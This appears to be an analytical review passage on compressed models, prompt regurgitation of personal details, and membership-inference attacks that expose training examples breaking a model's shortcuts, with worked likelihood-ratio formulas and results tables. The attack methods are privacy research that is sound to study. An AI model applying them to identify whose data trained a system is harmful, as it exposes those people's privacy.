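Lin and colleagues conclude that quantized larger models do better than small ones on every dimension. The larger models' overall scores were higher, but SmolLM2, the smallest model, had the best privacy score in the table. The fairness result depends on the choice of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, because the quantized versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters had lower fairness scores than all four small models. Quantization did not cause these low scores, since the unquantized versions scored 30.0% and 28.3%.

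There is better evidence that quantization preserves a model's existing behaviour. With GPTQ, the method in the table, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's overall score was 64.9% before quantization, 64.9% at 8 bits, 63.9% at 4 and 63.3% at 3. The quantized version will probably score much like the original on average, so a developer should choose the original carefully.

Pruning did more damage. The researchers pruned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by two methods, each in two variants. One variant could delete parameters anywhere. The stricter one, which suits some graphics cards, had to delete two of every four neighbouring parameters. Overall scores fell in every case, usually most under the stricter variant. With one method, the stricter variant lowered Llama 3.1's ethics score from 81% to 60% and its robustness score from 72% to 47%, but doubled its fairness score from 36% to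 72%. Such a damaged model is unlikely to have become fairer. It may have stopped responding properly to the questions, like the BBQ models that always answered A.

Lin and colleagues also distilled the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 into the 3-billion-parameter version, which raised the smaller model's overall score from 54.9% to 56.5%. They attribute the gain to the stronger teacher, but the teacher scored only 55.2% overall, and its fairness score was lower than the student's before distillation. The instruction data used for the distillation could explain the gain. Testing this would require training the 3-billion-parameter model on the same data without a teacher.

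### Copying from the prompt

A compressed model can also reveal information that it never learned in training. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) presents a program that replaces personal details in documents with invented ones, without sending the documents to an outside service. The program uses Bonsai-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters stored at 1 bit each. The prompt showed the model three examples of a real detail and its replacement, followed by the detail to replace.

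In a first version, the model often just copied an example. It replaced a Chinese name, a Japanese name and a German name with "Alice Johnson", the replacement in the first example. It also turned a Chinese address into "123 Main Street, Boston".

To test whether 1-bit storage caused the failures, Sadani and Kumar gave five of the failed prompts to a version of the model whose parameters can take three values, or about 1.58 bits each. Its outputs were identical to those of the 1-bit version, and the researchers conclude that the prompt, not quantization, was the cause. But both versions are extremely compressed, and the researchers report no test of a full-precision model, so the comparison cannot rule out that low precision contributed.

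Changing the prompt helped. When the researchers chose examples in the same language as the input and varied them between inputs, the model produced plausible local names, but it still took many of them from the prompt. In 160 English documents, it used only 10 different names for 274 mentions of people, while a simple random generator used 31. Its five most common names all came from the part of the examples that stood for real people. If a developer had used actual customers as examples, their names could have appeared in other people's documents.

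Copying from the prompt differs from training-data leakage because the text is available to the model while it writes, so the model doesn't need to have stored it in its parameters. A small model's limited capacity, which makes it forget most of its training data, therefore offers no protection. The people at risk are those named in the examples, the conversation or any documents that the software adds to the prompt, rather than those named in the training data.

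Removing the text from the prompt and trying again usually distinguishes memorized text from text copied from the prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a case that passes this check for training-data leakage. After answering a question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions from the same test, in order and with their answers, although none of them were in its prompt.

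Leaks from a prompt and leaks from training data also need different remedies. If a hospital uses Anna Keller's discharge letter as an example in its prompt, her name could appear in another patient's summary even though the model never trained on her letter. The hospital can prevent this by using an invented letter instead. If the model memorized her letter during fine-tuning, changing the prompt does not remove it from the model's parameters.

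## Whether examples that break the pattern leak more

The people a model misjudges because of a shortcut may also be those whose data it leaks most. Studies usually measure only one of these harms. Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, measured both by running a membership-inference attack separately on each group in five datasets with known shortcuts. In the two photograph collections, examples that didn't fit the shortcut were much easier to identify as training data than those that did. The results for text and satellite images were less clear.

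Four of the datasets are familiar: Waterbirds, CelebA, MNLI and CivilComments. The fifth, FMoW, contains satellite images of 62 types of land use, such as airports and hospitals, and a model might use the region of the world as a shortcut. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet50 with 23.5 million parameters on the images and a BERT model on the text, and chose settings to limit overfitting.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

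A plain loss threshold works badly on unusual examples. A photograph of a duck in a forest may have a high loss even if the model was trained on it, so the threshold would wrongly classify it as absent from the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) introduced the likelihood-ratio attack, which accounts for this by estimating the loss on the same photograph for models trained with and without it.

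The attacker trains a set of shadow models, which imitate the target model and use similar data. Half of them train on the photograph in question and half do not. For each model, the attacker takes the probability $p$ of the correct label and converts it to a score $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the scores of the models that saw the photograph and another to the rest, and computes

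$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(\phi_{\text{target}} \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}))}{\Pr(\phi_{\text{target}} \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}))}.$$

A high ratio means that the target behaves like a model that trained on the photograph.

Suppose shadow models give the forest duck's correct label a probability of 0.2 if they weren't trained on the photograph and 0.5 if they were, for scores of −1.39 and 0. For a duck on a lake, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.955, with scores of 2.94 and 3.06. If every curve has a standard deviation of 1 and the target model's score equals the average for models trained on the photograph, the ratio is 2.6 for the forest duck and 1.006 for the lake duck. The attacker therefore gets some evidence that the forest duck was in the training data, but almost none for the lake duck.

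### Results by group

Zhang and colleagues trained 32 shadow models each for Waterbirds and CelebA, and 16 for each of the other datasets. Each model trained on half the data, so the groups are half their usual size. The table shows the attack's AUC for the photographs, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Dataset | Group | Members | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 1,749 | 0.518 |
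| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 528 | 0.605 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 92 | 0.751 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 28 | 0.858 |
| CelebA | Men, not blond | 33,437 | 0.506 |
| CelebA | Women, not blond | 35,814 | 0.531 |
| CelebA | Blond women | 11,440 | 0.598 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 693 | 0.805 |

(The paper's group names for CelebA do not fit the known group sizes, so the names here follow the sizes.)

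At a false-alarm rate of about 3%, the attack caught 31% of the waterbirds on land but only 3% of the landbirds on land, no better than guessing. On CelebA, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 4.6% of blond men and 0.27% of men who were not blond. The four CelebA groups rank in the same order by leakage as by error rate in the unpruned classifiers that Hooker and colleagues tested. For Waterbirds as a whole, the AUC was only 0.554, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the higher leakage among waterbirds on land.

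The Waterbirds figure is imprecise because 31% of 28 photographs is only about nine. A single false alarm among 28 non-members is a rate of 3.6%, so the researchers could not use the stricter 0.1% threshold there. The CelebA result is based on many more people. The gap also appeared on Waterbirds with two other attacks.

The method of testing probably exaggerates the leakage as well. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, show that drawing every training set from one fixed collection makes the models more alike than models trained on fresh data would be. If the scores follow bell curves, then

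$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi(a/b),$$

where $a$ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, $b^2$ is the sum of their variances and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training on random halves of a dataset can shrink both variances to half their proper size, which makes $a/b$ up to $\sqrt 2$ times too large. As a rough estimate, the full correction would lower the AUC for waterbirds on land from 0.86 to 0.78 and leave landbirds on land at about 0.51. Most of the gap would remain.

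Even a group's average can hide the most exposed individuals. Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attack identified one example 99.9% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, while the average identification rate across examples was 4%.

#### Text and satellite images

In MNLI, sentence pairs with a negation such as "never" are usually contradictions. The table shows the attack's AUC for each kind of pair.

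| Relation between the sentences | Without negation | With negation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.744 | 0.568 |
| Entailment (the second follows) | 0.720 | 0.774 |
| Neutral | 0.758 | 0.837 |

Negation made entailed and neutral pairs easier to identify as training data, as expected if they are exceptions to the shortcut, but it made contradictions much harder to identify. The shortcut already gives the right answer for those contradictions, so training on any one of them changes the model little.

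Zhang and colleagues also report a fourfold gap on CivilComments, but this is weak evidence. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack caught 0.44% of the comments in one group, or little more than one comment out of 304. That was also the highest rate among the 16 groups, and AUCs were close to 0.5 in all of them. The models seem to have leaked almost nothing about any group, at least to this attack.

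The researchers noted that FMoW was the exception. African images were among the rarest and had an unusual mix of land uses, yet their AUC was 0.815, slightly below the 0.840 for the whole dataset. The model was right on 92% of its training images but only 51% of new ones. It had evidently memorized images from every region, so leakage could not differ much between regions.

### Why exceptions leave a trace

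When a shortcut handles most of the data, storing details of an ordinary photograph does little to lower the model's loss. The background is enough to label a duck on a lake correctly, whether or not that photograph was in the training set. For a duck in a forest, the shortcut gives the wrong label. The model can lower its loss on that photograph by learning to recognize ducks or by storing something specific to the photograph. If it stores something specific, its answer depends on having seen the photograph, which is what the attack detects. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the rule with the fewest exceptions to memorize, which suggests that those exceptions are more likely to leak.

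Zhang and colleagues support this explanation with a memorization score,

$$d = \frac{|\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}|}{\sigma_{\text{in}}+\sigma_{\text{out}}},$$

which was higher on average for the exceptions in every dataset but FMoW. However, the score comes from the same shadow models and nearly the same comparison as the attack, so it mostly restates the result. The MNLI contradictions are better evidence, because there the shortcut went with less leakage for the group it served.

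A model can leak an exception without learning to classify it correctly. On Waterbirds, the models correctly classified only half of the training photographs from the group they did worst on. If training raises the probability of the right label from 0.1 to 0.3, the model's answer is still wrong, but the attacker gets a signal.

Rarity also matters apart from any shortcut. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, ran the likelihood-ratio attack on groups in tables of personal data, such as bank and court records, and found that the smallest groups were the most exposed. They estimate how much leaving out example $i$ from group $g$ would change the model's score for it:

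$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{1}{n_g}\,\nabla_\theta s(x_i)^{\top} H_g^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i).$$

Here $n_g$ is the size of the group, $s$ is the model's score for the example, $H_g$ describes the curvature of the loss for the group, and the last term is the example's gradient. One waterbird on land is 1/28 of its group's training examples, while one landbird on land is 1/1,749.

The last term helps explain why small groups do not always leak more. In MNLI, contradictions with negation are only a fifth as common as those without, yet they leaked far less. When the shortcut already leads the model to a confident, correct answer, the example's gradient is close to zero and a small $n_g$ makes little difference. The formula is an approximation for simple models whose groups barely affect each other, so it helps explain the mechanism but does not predict results for ResNet50.

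Examples that break the pattern may not leak more from models that generate images. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that such models memorize typical images more than unusual ones, in experiments that included CelebA portraits. These models do not predict labels, so a portrait of a blond man does not contradict a classification rule.

### Simpler tasks with wider gaps

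To find out why FMoW showed no gap, Zhang and colleagues merged its 62 classes into 16 and then into 4. Average leakage fell as the task became simpler, but the attack still identified about 6% of the African images at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The gap widened because images from most other regions leaked less.

The researchers suggest that the model learned fewer features for the simpler task. Three independent directions accounted for about 95% of the variation in its internal representations when the task had 4 classes, compared with 25 when it had 62. The representations of images from Africa also changed less than those of images from other regions. These results fit the explanation but do not establish it. Merging classes can also change how well the region predicts the answer, and the estimate for Africa had a standard error of 1.8 points in the original task.

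Many sensitive decisions have only two outcomes. For example, a hospital model that sorts letters into "urgent" and "not urgent" might leak little on average but still expose the patients who don't fit its usual pattern.

### Better accuracy with the same leakage

If exceptions leak because the model relies on a shortcut, reducing that reliance should protect them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with group DRO, which minimizes the worst group's loss, and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a model normally and then retrains only its last layer on data with equal-sized groups. The table shows the share of the most exposed group's training examples that the attack identified, at false-alarm rates of about 3% for Waterbirds and 0.1% for the other datasets.

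| Dataset | Training | Worst-group error on new data | Members caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 65.7% | 30.9% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 21.9% | 31.1% |
| Waterbirds | DFR | 22.3% | 33.2% |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 57.3% | 4.6% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 13.9% | 4.6% |
| CelebA | DFR | 16.0% | 4.8% |
| MNLI | Ordinary | 38.2% | 8.3% |
| MNLI | Group DRO | 27.0% | 9.1% |
| MNLI | DFR | 28.7% | 7.8% |

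Both methods made the classifiers much fairer, but neither consistently reduced leakage. DFR changes only the last layer, so whatever the model stored in earlier layers about particular photographs remains. Group DRO changes the whole network, but the resulting internal representations were almost as similar to an ordinary model's as two ordinary models' are to each other. On Waterbirds, its memorization scores for the exceptions were even higher, plausibly because the method puts more pressure on the model to fit them.

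The attack may also have underestimated leakage from the fairer models. Zhang and colleagues attacked them using shadow models trained in the ordinary way, and an attacker who trained the shadow models with the target's method might do better.

A smaller gap between training and test accuracy does not reliably mean less leakage here. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the ratio of test loss to training loss closely tracks the attack's success, and proposed it as a way to monitor risk that takes little compute. But on CelebA, group DRO cut the gap in worst-group accuracy from 20 points to 6 without changing leakage. A developer who balances a model for fairness therefore still has to test privacy for each group.

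Suleymanov and colleagues found mixed results for other fairness methods. One that constrains the model during training lowered leakage in random forests, which combine many decision trees, but did poorly in single trees and neural networks. Giving underrepresented groups more weight reduced leakage slightly at best.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits leakage directly. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one example can change the probability of any outcome only slightly. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible trained models, a method $\mathcal M$ must satisfy

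$$\Pr[\mathcal M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection. The usual method for neural networks limits how far any single example can move the parameters in one step, then adds random noise.

The definition of differential privacy also limits membership inference. If we ignore the tiny $\delta$, an attack with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can catch at most $e^{\varepsilon}\times 0.1\%$ of members. This cap is 0.27% when $\varepsilon$ is 1. When $\varepsilon$ is 8, it is nearly 300% and so rules nothing out, although the noise may still help in practice.

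Zhang and colleagues tried values of $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 128. On CelebA, with a pretrained model, stricter settings could reduce leakage from the most exposed group, but they lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, leakage hardly changed with $\varepsilon$. The researchers had to train these models from scratch because the usual pretraining images overlap with the bird photographs, which would have invalidated the guarantee. The guarantee forces leakage to be low when $\varepsilon$ is 1, so leakage was probably low at every setting, perhaps because the models learned little that was useful.

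The noise can make the model worse for particular groups. Suleymanov and colleagues found that differential privacy brought the attack close to chance for most groups, but sometimes greatly reduced accuracy for some people. In random forests trained on the bank data, accuracy fell by 35 to 40 points for people with the favourable outcome and rose by 2 to 4 points for everyone else. The favourable outcome was rarer, so the noisy model probably predicted the more common one by default. Some fairness measures improved, but mainly because the model had become worse for groups it used to serve well.

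### Shortcuts learned from a few examples

A classifier can also learn a shortcut from a rare feature. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes an earlier case in which the only training photograph with a pink background showed Tony Blair. The classifier then rated other pictures with pink backgrounds as more likely to show him. An outsider could have discovered the background colour of his training photograph by testing pictures with different background colours.

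Yang and colleagues added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or faint noise, to a few training images of one class. They then added the pattern to new images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a set threshold. With the strongest noise pattern, one to three images with the pattern among at least 50,000 were enough for a model to learn the association. When few training images had the pattern, a membership-inference attack was also generally more accurate on those images than on others.

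Penalizing large weights and adding noise to the inputs weakened the association, but two methods for deleting data from a trained model left it almost intact. One of them was to train the model for 70 more passes through the data without the marked images. A photograph may therefore still affect a model's answers after someone has it removed from the training set.

Yang and colleagues also compared networks of different sizes. Fully connected networks with about 204,000, 335,000 and 932,000 parameters learned the patterns about equally easily, as did ResNets with 270,000 to 1.7 million. VGG16, with 134 million parameters, was slightly less susceptible than the ResNets. The researchers contrast this with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that larger models did worse, but the situations differ because the patterns Yang and colleagues planted never pointed to a wrong label in training, so a larger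 network had no exceptions to memorize. The size comparison also covers only how easily networks learned the patterns, not how much they leaked, because the researchers ran the membership-inference attack on a single architecture for each dataset.

### The missing experiment on model size

Zhang and colleagues did not vary model size, which is the main limit of their work. They compared eight image architectures on Waterbirds, all with between 21.6 and 27.8 million parameters. Worst-group error ranged from 48% to 66%, yet no architecture was consistently harder to attack. Suleymanov and colleagues found that random forests leaked more than single trees or neural networks, and they attribute this to complexity, but they were comparing different kinds of model rather than different sizes of the same kind.

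*EL-MIA* (2025) did vary model size, in language models. During the first three passes through the data, texts with more sensitive details, such as names, were harder to identify as members. With further training, they became easier to identify than other texts in the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Larger models may therefore expose complex records that smaller ones do not, but the study did not measure shortcuts. The scaling law of Morris and colleagues predicts an average over all examples, so it does not show whether those that break the pattern leak more as models grow.

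No published study seems to vary the size of one kind of model and measure both harms. An experiment could do this with networks of one design, ranging from too narrow to fit the exceptions to far wider than necessary. *Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) studies how much capacity and training time networks need to fit images with random labels, which could help in choosing the widths. It found that larger datasets can require fewer passes per example for complete memorization, so the experiment should also vary the length of training. Otherwise, researchers might confuse a small network's lack of capacity with slow learning.

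Each network would train on a random half of the photographs. Any network could then be the target, with the others of its size as shadow models. Training 64 networks at each of six sizes would take 384 runs. Zhang and colleagues used about 600 hours of computing for 144 shadow models, so at that rate the experiment would take about 1,600 hours.

The dataset would need far more exceptions than Waterbirds has, because measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.1% takes at least 1,000 non-members in each group. The pictures are composites, so researchers could make more. They could also train a second set of networks with the same number of waterbirds on land but fewer ordinary pictures, so that the background no longer predicted the bird. If the waterbirds on land then leaked less, the shortcut would be a likelier cause of the leakage than their small number.

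Leakage of the exceptions would probably rise with width, whether small networks lack capacity or large ones have spare capacity. Error on new exceptions would distinguish the two cases, since it would fall in the first and stay high in the second. A larger network might also learn to recognize birds so well that few photographs remained exceptions, and then both error and leakage could fall. This is most likely with pretrained networks, but lower error may not reduce leakage. On Waterbirds, group DRO cut worst-group error by two thirds, and the attack still identified as many of the exceptions as before.
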